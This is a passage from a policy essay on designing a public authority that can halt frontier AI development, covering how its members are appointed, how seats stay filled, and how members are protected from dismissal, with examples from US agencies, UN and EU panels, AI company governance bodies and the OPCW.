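Expertise did not guarantee that the members could work together, either. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, describes earlier assessments that blamed the agency's decline largely on "divisive and dysfunctional relationships" among its members. A screening committee for a pause authority could watch finalists discuss a test case as a group, and would learn more about how they work together from that than from their references.

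Party limits restrain only the larger party. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US labour law, has five seats, two of which by tradition go to the party out of power. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed one Republican and one Democrat, which left a 3–1 Republican majority and an empty Democratic seat, according to Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026). By custom the board needs three votes to overrule its earlier decisions, so the Republicans could do so without the Democrat. Balancing a pause authority by party may also fail to balance its members' views on AI, since both American parties contain people who want to slow AI development and people who do not.

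The Senate's check can be weak as well. Wiessner's *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026) reports that the Senate approved those two nominees in a single block with more than 70 others, by 51 votes to 47. Two months earlier, a Senate committee had held one hearing for 11 nominees. Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026) reports that one of them received no individual questions, and that the committee's senior Democrat said two had not completed their FBI background checks. Block votes fill seats faster, but a senator who objects to one nominee must also vote against dozens of others.

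A body that only advises on appointments can also lose all its members. By law, the president may not appoint a director of the National Science Foundation until the National Science Board has had a chance to make recommendations. In 2026 all 22 members of that board lost their seats at once, while a nomination for director was pending, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). Whoever screens candidates for a pause authority therefore needs protection from removal by the person who makes the appointments.

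The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has borrowed the American model. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the US government's AI testing institute into an independent agency that licenses frontier developers. The president would nominate commissioners to staggered terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and would choose the chair. No party could hold more than half the seats plus one. That would allow one party three seats on a five-member panel, but four on a six-member panel, or two thirds of the votes.

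The proposal applies these rules to the commissioners but gives the power to order a shutdown to a separate AI Security Board. That board would set the thresholds for licences and be "staffed by experts", but the proposal does not specify who would appoint them. ControlAI's British version, which places the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, leaves the same question open. If the commissioners chose the board, the president and Senate would still have some influence over it. If the agency's chair chose it alone, one presidential appointee could decide who may halt a developer.

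### Open competition at the UN and in the EU

An open call reaches people politicians haven't heard of. The UN's scientific panel on AI attracted more than 2,600 candidates for 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applications, according to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Spending half an hour on each application would take 1,300 hours, or about eight months' work for one person, so the initial screening matters a great deal.

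The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The assembly has 193 members, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), so 72 did not take part. The United States objected to the panel as constituted and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate.

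Ukraine's delegate said the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. But the assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could record its objection only by abstaining on all 40 members. Mexico regretted the vote for that reason. A list can be balanced across regions and disciplines, and separate votes could upset that balance. The risk is smaller for a pause authority with seven members, so its confirming body could vote on each name.

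All 40 terms also end on the same day, 11 February 2029. If the next list is late or the assembly rejects it, every seat will be vacant.

The European Commission runs its own competition to choose members of the EU's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to dangerous models under the AI Act. The act requires members to have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, to be independent of AI providers, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission may appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. It decides the number after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It must also aim for a fair balance of gender and geography.

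These are sensible criteria, but the Commission interprets them, screens the applicants, chooses the members and later decides whose term to renew. Nobody else confirms its decisions. The panel also sends its alerts to the Commission, which might not want one about a company it is trying to attract to Europe. The Future of Life Institute's two-week deadline for publishing declarations would let outsiders check the screening of ties, one of the five steps, but not the judgement of competence or the choice among applicants who pass.

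### Committees and trusts inside companies

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and appointed the chief executive, Sam Altman, to it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. According to The Decoder, the four members after Altman left that September were Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) still described a committee of four, all from OpenAI's boards. Kolter remained chair in September 2026.

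The committee's present powers rest on commitments OpenAI made when it reorganised as a company controlled by a non-profit. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee belongs to the non-profit and can require safety measures up to "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. In safety decisions, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

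The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right might extend to training as well as releases, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it. The attorney general has no say in who sits on the committee. The non-profit must notify him before making any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require his consent.

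A September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, found both good and bad signs. Kolter had testified in court that the committee twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. But its members serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is also unknown whether anyone told them about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face breach. A committee that depends on the company for information may never learn about a problem that warrants a halt.

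The non-profit's board appoints the committee from among its own directors, so its overlap with the company's board matters. In September, Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also serve on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed with Delaware to have at least two such directors within a year of the reorganisation, or by late October 2026, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain notes that the two directors OpenAI had added by then sat on both boards and run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

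At Anthropic, by contrast, five trustees with no financial stake in the company select and remove some of its directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They hold a special class of shares that at first let them elect one of five directors, later two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it.

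The trustees cannot halt a model themselves. They can elect directors, and the directors can instruct or replace the chief executive, who can stop the work. This process could take weeks, and the directors may not vote as the trustees hope. The trust is also less secure than its board majority suggests, because the 2023 design lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent.

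Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their successors in consultation with the company. This keeps shareholders and politicians out of the choice. But people tend to appoint others they already know and respect, and no outsider can object. The trustees have nevertheless broadened their group by adding Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer with experience in international affairs. Self-selection would be harder to defend for a pause authority, because its decisions would bind companies and affect people who never agreed to the arrangement.

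### Drawing lots for the public seats

Sortition replaces the fourth step's choice with a lottery. Organisers usually write to a large random sample of addresses, ask who is willing to serve, and then draw a balanced group from the volunteers. If they send 20,000 letters and 4% of recipients agree, they will have 800 volunteers for a panel of 100. If graduates are 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, the organisers can reserve 70 places for people without degrees.

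Volunteers differ from everyone else in ways that quotas may miss. People who distrust government may throw the invitation away, and so may people with two jobs. Pay, childcare and a legal right to time off work would make it easier for people with two jobs to take part. The organisers could also ask about attitudes to technology in the invitation and balance the panel on the answers, but whoever chose the question would gain some influence over the panel.

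The method of drawing members also matters. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan et al., 2021) showed that a widely used procedure gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection because it rarely needed them to fill its quotas. The paper presents an alternative that makes the lowest individual chance as high as the quotas permit. A pause authority should publish its quotas and algorithm and hold the final draw in public.

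The larger panel that sets the acceptable level of risk can come straight from this draw. A second draw, from panel members who volunteer and pass the vetting, could select the few lay members who vote on halts. This would be better than letting a minister pick them. The vetting officers could still exclude people they disliked, so they should have to give each rejected candidate a reason and a right of appeal.

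### How empty seats disable a body

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members for a quorum. It fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired on 31 January 2025, and to one that October, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). It still had one member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a report by the campaign site nuclear-news that blames presidents of both parties.

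The law contained three safeguards against this, and none of them worked:

- **A deadline.** The president has 180 days from the end of a member's term to nominate a successor. The only penalty for missing it is having to send a Senate committee an explanation, and another every 90 days.
- **Acting powers.** Without a quorum, the chair can make recommendations for up to a year, but only if another member agrees. Once a single member remained, nobody was left to agree.
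- **Service past the end of a term.** A member whose term has expired may stay only if leaving would cost the board its quorum. When Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025, the quorum had already gone, so he had to leave, as ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch* explains.

Until Congress changed the rule in 2019, members could stay after their terms expired until a successor took office. Under the old rule, Summers could have remained, and the board would have had two members. GAO cites the change as one reason the board's vacancies are hard to manage. The old rule also had a drawback, since a member whose term had expired knew that the president could end their stay at any time by nominating someone else.

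The board's staff kept working, and Summers delegated some powers to senior officials before he left. But The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the agency could offer only informal advice. The energy secretary has to answer the board's formal recommendations, even when rejecting them. Officials had warned GAO that the Energy Department might take a depleted board less seriously. According to nuclear-news, the department has since refused the board access to several weapons facilities, including Los Alamos, although there is no proof that the vacancies were the reason.

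The NLRB recovered faster. It lost its quorum in January 2025 after the president dismissed a member, and could not decide cases for nearly a year, according to Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength*. The law firm's *Agency Update* records that the president announced two nominees on 17 July. The Senate confirmed them on 18 December, and the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026) reports that they took office on 7 January. The two agencies had the same number of seats and the same quorum. The difference was that the administration wanted a working labour board of its own choosing. A president who dislikes halts might not want a working pause authority.

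Slow appointments can disable a body without anyone intending it. Suppose a body has seven members, needs five for a quorum, and has one term ending each year. If each seat takes six months to fill, half a seat is vacant on average. If each takes three years, three seats are vacant at any time and the body cannot act. Resignations and deaths create more vacancies.

Better safeguards would fill the seat when the appointer does nothing. Under the UN's model rules for commercial arbitration, if a party fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other side can ask an outside authority to do it, so neither party can stop the case by waiting. American law has a similar rule for federal prosecutors. The attorney general may appoint a temporary US attorney for 120 days, after which the district court may fill the post. When judges in New Jersey did so in July 2025, the Justice Department dismissed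 their choice, which shows that a default appointer is of little use if the original appointer can remove the person chosen.

The committee that drew up the shortlist could be the default appointer for a pause authority. If the president had not chosen within 30 days, the first name on the list would go to the Senate, and if the Senate had not voted within a further 60 days, that person would take the seat. The US Constitution probably forbids this for full members. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that officials who make final decisions no superior can review must be principal officers. Only the president can appoint principal officers, with the Senate's consent. If a cabinet secretary could overturn halt orders, Congress would have more freedom in deciding how members are appointed, but the members would lose their independence.

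To get around the problem, the president could nominate and the Senate confirm an alternate together with each member, and the law would move the alternate into the seat when it fell vacant. Members should also be able to stay for up to a year after their terms end, whether or not a quorum depends on it. With both rules, a president would have to neglect several appointments for years before the authority stopped working. Countries without the American rule could also use a default appointer.

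### Dividing the five steps

Existing bodies differ most in who controls the middle of the process.

| Body | Names come from | Screening | Choice | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | White House | White House, Senate | President | Senate |
| DNFSB | White House, with an Academy list | White House, Senate | President | Senate |
| UN panel | Open call | UN bodies | Secretary-General | General Assembly |
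| EU panel | Open call | Commission | Commission | None |
| OpenAI's committee | Non-profit board | Non-profit board | Non-profit board | None |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees | Trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees | None |

An American pause authority could combine the UN panel's open call for candidates with the individual confirmation votes that Senate rules allow. Congress would define each seat in the statute. A screening committee would advertise the seats, test the candidates, check them for conflicts of interest and publish three names for each seat. The president would nominate one of the three, and the Senate would vote on each nominee separately.

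This moves much of the power to the screening committee, which again raises the question of who appoints its members. One answer is to reserve its seats for people who hold other offices, such as the president of the National Academy of Sciences, the head of a national laboratory and a retired judge whom the courts designate. Few of them will have got their jobs because of their views on AI. They would need help from working evaluators, because an academy may otherwise give too much weight to publication records. No one on the committee should be eligible for a seat on the body that can halt development.

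A president might refuse to be bound by the shortlist, and lawyers disagree about whether Congress can impose one for a principal officer. A weaker rule would let the president nominate someone who isn't on the list but require published reasons. In the example at the start of this section, the weaker rule would no longer keep the average at 25, but the Senate and the public could still compare the nominee with the three people the president passed over.

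### From the call to the first meeting

With every deadline met, the process could take about six months:

| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–45 | The screening committee advertises the seats and collects applications |
| 46–90 | It tests candidates on a flawed safety case and checks their ties; security vetting begins |
| 91–120 | It publishes the shortlists and declarations of interest and hears objections |
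| 121–135 | The president chooses a member and an alternate for each seat |
| 136–165 | The Senate votes on each nominee |
| 166–180 | Members and alternates train, and the members hold their first meeting |

The UN panel moved at about the same speed. The General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025), and appointed the members 170 days later. Their first report came out in July 2026. The UN had far more applicants, but it did not have to obtain security clearances or hold 14 separate confirmation votes.

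The Senate is the most likely cause of delay. The NLRB's two nominees waited 174 days from announcement to oath, while this timetable allows 30 days for the same steps. At that pace, a pause authority would hold its first meeting after about 320 days. A statute can set a deadline for a vote and limit debate, as American law does for some trade agreements, but this doesn't guarantee a vote on time, because each house can change its own rules.

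Vetting could take just as long. In the United States, full investigations for top-secret clearance have recently averaged about eight months, so one that began on day 46 would end near day 290. Candidates who already hold clearances could start at once. The others could start with interim clearance and hear unclassified evidence, as long as enough fully cleared members were available for any vote that depended on classified intelligence.

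Frontier models can change a great deal in six months, so the law creating a pause authority could include a stopgap. Until the new members first meet, the Commerce Secretary, whom the draft SAFE AI Act would put in charge of halts, could order one 72-hour halt on the advice of government testers. To keep the stopgap from becoming permanent, the law could let the authority begin work as soon as five of its seven members had taken office.

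## Protecting members from dismissal and pressure

A halt order costs a few companies a roughly known amount of money, while the far more numerous people it protects may never learn whether they were in danger. The companies therefore have much more reason to fight the members than anyone else has to defend them. If a halt cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by 20%, its owners would lose $200 billion. Spending $1 billion on lawyers, lobbyists and campaign donations would make sense if it raised their chance of recovering that loss by more than half a percentage point. A government that wants tax revenue from the companies, or fears falling behind a rival state, may side with them.

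Retaliation against members can take at least six forms. The first is dismissal, and the usual defence against it is for-cause removal, a rule that members can lose their seats only for reasons listed in the law, such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

| Retaliation | Protection | What the protection cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | For-cause removal, with notice and a hearing | Stop members from resigning under pressure |
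| Non-renewal | A single term that nobody can renew | Stop members from thinking about their next job |
| Budget cuts | A levy on developers, with the formula set in law | Stop the legislature from changing the formula |
| Abolition | A founding treaty or a constitutional clause | Keep states in the treaty, or prevent an amendment |
| Lawsuits against members | Immunity for official acts and a publicly funded defence | Stop a court from suspending the halt order itself |
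| Personal threats | Security for members and their families | Undo the effects of a public smear |

If a levy on developers' current revenue funds the authority, a long halt will shrink the authority's budget, which gives members a reason to end the halt. Basing the levy on the previous three years' spending on computing power would reduce the shortfall, and a reserve could cover the rest.

If members can be removed only for cause, opponents may also search their private lives for one. In 2025 Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, asked the Justice Department to investigate Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), over alleged mortgage fraud. President Trump cited the allegations when he tried to dismiss her that August. As of June 2026 there was no indication that an investigation was moving forward, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme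 Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*. Checking candidates' declarations before they take office would also leave opponents less to find afterwards.

### How many seats one president can fill

Staggered terms end in different years, so nobody can replace the whole body at once. Longer terms reduce the number of seats a president fills on schedule. With seven seats and seven-year terms, one term ends each year, so a president fills four seats in a four-year term and gets a majority only in the fourth year. With seven seats and 14-year terms, one term ends every two years, so the president fills two.

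If a halt takes four votes and ending one takes five, four appointees who oppose halts can block every new one, but they need a fifth vote to lift a halt already in force. Two appointees can't do either alone.

Members who leave early weaken this protection. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. Under 14-year terms, five members have terms that outlast the president's four-year term, and each of them has a 34% chance of leaving during it (1 − 0.9⁴). The president therefore fills an average of 1.7 seats in addition to those that open when terms expire.

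| Chance that a member leaves early in any year | Seats filled with 7-year terms (average) | Seats filled with 14-year terms (average) | Chance of a majority with 14-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.9 | 23% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.7 | 56% |

The Federal Reserve's board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). On that schedule, each president should appoint two members in four years. But Donald Trump added four new governors between 2017 and 2021, and Joe Biden added four between 2021 and 2025, because governors often leave early and some seats were already empty.

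Confirming alternates together with the members can solve most of this problem. If an alternate serves out the term of a member who leaves early, the current president has no vacancy to fill, and members can't time their resignations so that a president they like picks their successors. However, alternates have to stay qualified and available for years, perhaps without ever serving.

### Long terms and knowledge that ages

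A member who began a 14-year term in late 2012 would be finishing it now. When they started, the latest breakthrough in AI was a neural network that could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They might still be good at weighing risks, but they would have had to learn almost everything about frontier models while in office.

Technical knowledge goes out of date faster than judgement about acceptable risk, so the four technical members could serve eight years and the three lay members 12. If one technical term ended every two years and one lay term every four, a president would fill three of the seven seats through scheduled vacancies in a four-year term, one short of a majority. Eight years is a long time in this field, so technical members would need to keep testing models alongside the staff. Longer terms would also ease the shortage of candidates, because four technical members and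 two technical alternates would take seven or eight people over a decade, compared with 20 if each served three years.

Renewable terms give whoever decides on renewal leverage over members, especially in their final year or two, when they are most experienced. The European Central Bank avoids this by appointing its executive board members for a single eight-year term. Renewal does let a body keep good members and quietly drop weak ones without having to prove misconduct. That is a reasonable argument for making two-year terms renewable, because members would otherwise have to leave just after finishing their training. The argument is much weaker for eight-year terms, and a pause authority should prefer single terms.

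### What US law still allows

For 90 years, the US Congress could protect members of regulatory commissions from dismissal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the commission's work was partly judicial and partly legislative, so its members did not exercise the president's executive power.

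Congress gave the NRC the same protection, but in June 2025 the White House dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, anyway. The email he received gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC's creation in 1975, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. His term ran through 2029, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). Even the industry's professional society, the American Nuclear Society (2025), warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. Some AI developers may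 also come to oppose such removals, since customers will trust an approval less if they suspect that the members feared for their jobs.

The Supreme Court removed the legal basis for such protection a year later. *Trump v. Slaughter (2026)* began when Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that officers who use this power act for the president, and that the president can't answer for officers he can't dismiss. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and the Court regards each of these as an executive act. The Court also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

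A halt order would almost certainly count as an executive act too. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The president could therefore probably dismiss members of a federal pause authority at will. The ruling may also expose the technical staff to dismissal. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out that a president can tell an agency's head to dismiss a subordinate, and dismiss the head for refusing. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that the Court later declined to review the firing of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board.

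So far the Federal Reserve is the one exception. In *Slaughter* the Court left its status open, noting that it may follow the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced early monetary policy without full presidential control. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection five to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. A court can also keep a governor in office while she challenges her removal. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were sufficient cause.

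The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. An advocate for a pause authority could ask the same question, but the majority looks for founding-era precedents, and there is no obvious one for a body that stops private research.

Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums, supermajority votes and the Senate's power to refuse nominees, and warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. A quorum protects a pause authority only where developers need its members' approval to proceed. If a president then dismisses too many members, the body loses its quorum and can't approve the developers' next model. The president can't fill the seats with acting members, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act does not cover multi-member boards of this kind, so replacements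 need the Senate's consent. This gives a president a reason not to dismiss many members at once, but a president with a friendly Senate could still replace them one by one.

Another option is to have one body assess the danger and another order the halt. *Slaughter* leaves room for bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could probably protect the members of a panel that investigates frontier systems and publishes its findings, and let a federal judge, who holds office for life, issue the halt order. If only the Commerce Department could request the order, the president could block a halt by forbidding the request, so the law might also let state attorneys general apply. The panel would no longer be a pause authority, because its findings would bind no one until a judge agreed.

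*Slaughter* is about the president and does not limit how states organise their own governments. California's constitution gives the members of its Public Utilities Commission staggered six-year terms. The legislature can remove a member for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, but only by a two-thirds vote of each house. If California creates its own shutdown power, it could give the same protections to the people who exercise it.

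### Stronger guarantees in the European Union

EU law can protect national regulators from their own governments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (2016), members of a country's data protection authority may not take instructions from anyone. They serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Each authority must also have its own staff and a separate public budget.

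A legal guarantee of independence did not keep Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, in office. At the end of 2011, with almost three years of his six-year term left, Hungary abolished his office and created a new authority under someone else. In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Hungary had broken EU law, which already required the regulator to be completely independent. The court held that a state may reorganise its regulator but must respect the commissioner's term when it does so. By the time of the ruling, Jóri's term had less than six months left, and the new authority's head stayed in office.

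Governors of national central banks have a faster remedy, because they can take their own government directly to the EU court. In February 2018 Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a corruption investigation. A year later the court annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence for it. Members of a pause authority would need the same right to go directly to court. Preferably they could also stay in office until the court ruled, because a ruling that took a year would come after most halts had ended.

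These guarantees work because the court is outside the government that wants to remove the member. They do not cover the Commission officials who enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those officials have civil-service protection, but they answer to politically appointed commissioners.

### The removal of José Bustani in 2002

The most powerful member state of an international body can have the kind of power over its officials that a president has at a national body. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its member states re-elected him in 2000, and in February 2001 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, wrote to praise his work, according to Mother Jones (2002).

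About a year later, the United States began a campaign to remove Bustani. Its statement to the member states, which the OPCW (2002) published, accused him of an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement". Bustani attributed the campaign to his preparations for Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought in inspectors while Washington was building its case for war. His plans "caused an uproar in Washington", he said in Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

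AP reports that in March 2002 John Bolton, a senior US official, met Bustani in The Hague and asked him to resign. When he refused, the United States brought a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's executive council of 41 states, but failed to win a majority. Washington then threatened to stop paying its 22% share of the budget. In April, at Washington's request, the OPCW convened a special session of all its member states, and it reports that 113 of them registered.

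On 22 April the states voted 48 to 7 to remove Bustani, with 43 abstaining. Removal required two thirds of the states attending and voting, and abstentions did not count (Brugger 2002), so the motion passed with 87%. If abstentions had counted, support would have been only 49% and he would have kept his job. Many delegates evidently wanted neither to defend him against the United States nor to vote against him. A treaty that creates a pause authority should require two thirds of all member states to remove anyone, so that abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against removal.

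Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He argued that the stated reason, a lack of confidence, was too vague and subjective, according to a copy of the case published by the Brazilian site Migalhas. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal as unlawful. *Judgment No. 2232* held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, so states can't end it whenever they like. The tribunal awarded him the pay he would have earned until May 2005 and €50,000 in further damages. By the time of the ruling, his successor had been in office for about a year.

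The ruling came too late to protect the OPCW from the pressure, and the damages were a weak deterrent because all the member states shared the cost. The ruling also depended on Bustani being an employee, but a *Casenote* on it observes that this was only one side of his job. Part-time members of a pause authority might have no employment contract to rely on, so the treaty would have to give them access to a tribunal and the right to keep voting until it decides their case.

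### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had almost complete protection from dismissal, because only the board itself could remove them. But most of them lost their seats within days in November 2023. On 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

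Toner says of the decision, in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors could no longer trust Altman and did not get the information they needed to do their job. She had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. According to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*, in October 2023 Altman criticised a paper she had co-written and then sought support for removing her from the board. The paper argued that the release of ChatGPT had pushed rivals to hurry out their own products.

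OpenAI's board lost because the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion was now in doubt. Text messages from 19 November, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, show part of the campaign. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, told Altman that the directors did not "care if everyone quits". Altman later suggested a petition in which all the staff would threaten to leave, and wrote that a new venture would have "the compute and the ip" (computing power and intellectual property).

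By 22 November the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had signed the staff letter, gave up their seats, and only D'Angelo remained. No court or shareholder had overruled the directors, and they could have kept their seats, but they might have had no company left to govern.

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust had led to it, not concerns about product safety. The crisis was not a dispute over halting a model, but it shows how a body with full legal authority can lose a conflict. The directors explained themselves in a single sentence, so staff and customers heard mostly from Altman's side. A pause authority should publish its reasons on the day it orders a halt, with confidential details removed.

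A developer's employees could not destroy a pause authority by resigning, because it would have its own staff and budget. But they could move to another company and continue the halted work there, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. A halt order should therefore apply to the work no matter who employs the people doing it, and should also bind the cloud companies that supply the computing power.

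### The case against members nobody can remove

Roberts also argues in *Slaughter* that when one elected person is responsible for all executive power, voters know whom to blame for a bad decision and whom to vote out. He adds that officials who are independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they often come to depend on Congress instead. His argument is a serious objection to a protected pause authority. Its members could delay a medicine or cause a country to lose its lead in AI, and the people harmed could not vote them out.

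Written reasons make members answer publicly for their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a review of a company's decision should judge how the company made it rather than how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. The same test suits a pause authority, since nobody can observe whether a halted system would have done harm. But an explanation gives no real accountability if it can't lead to any consequences, as Rosenbacke and colleagues also say of company records.

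A court can review an order to halt development and cancel it if the members exceeded their powers, broke their procedure or lacked evidence for their conclusion. Judges are poorly placed to make their own estimate of the probability of harm, so the law should not require them to. The timing of the review matters as much as the legal test. If the court suspends the halt while it considers the case, training restarts and the ruling may come too late. But a developer that has to wait a year for a ruling loses a year of training even if it wins. The law could let an order stand during the case unless it is plainly unlawful, and require a ruling within 60 days.

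Removal by fellow members deals with someone who leaks secrets or stops attending, without giving a government a way to pressure members. Rosenbacke and colleagues also provide for it in their seat plan. A majority could misuse this power to expel a dissenter, so the rules should bar removal for votes or opinions, require five of the other six members to agree, and let the accused member appeal to a court. In a federal American body, this power would exist alongside the president's power to dismiss members.

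An expiry date makes the legislature decide again whether it wants the body. The American law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials and whom the government could remove only for cause, had one. Congress let the law lapse in 1999, after investigations had angered both parties in turn. Supporters of the lapse could call that democratic control, and critics could say that politicians had got rid of people who investigated them. If a pause authority had an expiry date, developers who wanted it gone would only need Congress to do nothing. A ten-year life would outlast any one president, and the law could guarantee a vote on renewal and keep existing halt orders in force for a year after the body expires.

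## How states share the seats on an international body

A national pause authority can halt only the developers under its own government's jurisdiction. Stopping work in the United States and China at the same time would require an agreement between states and a body to run it. The states would have to decide who gets a seat and whether members represent governments.

### Delegates and independent members

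A delegate votes as their government instructs, and the vote commits that government. If the American delegate supports halting a training run in Texas, the American government can send inspectors to the data centre. The drawback, as with officials on a national body, is that a delegate's instructions may count for more than the evidence.

Members who serve in a personal capacity take no instructions from governments, so they can follow the evidence, but they can't make a government act on it. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, has 13 such members. If a country seriously endangers the aims of the main treaty, the board can recommend that other states stop trading narcotic medicines with it, but those states may ignore the recommendation.

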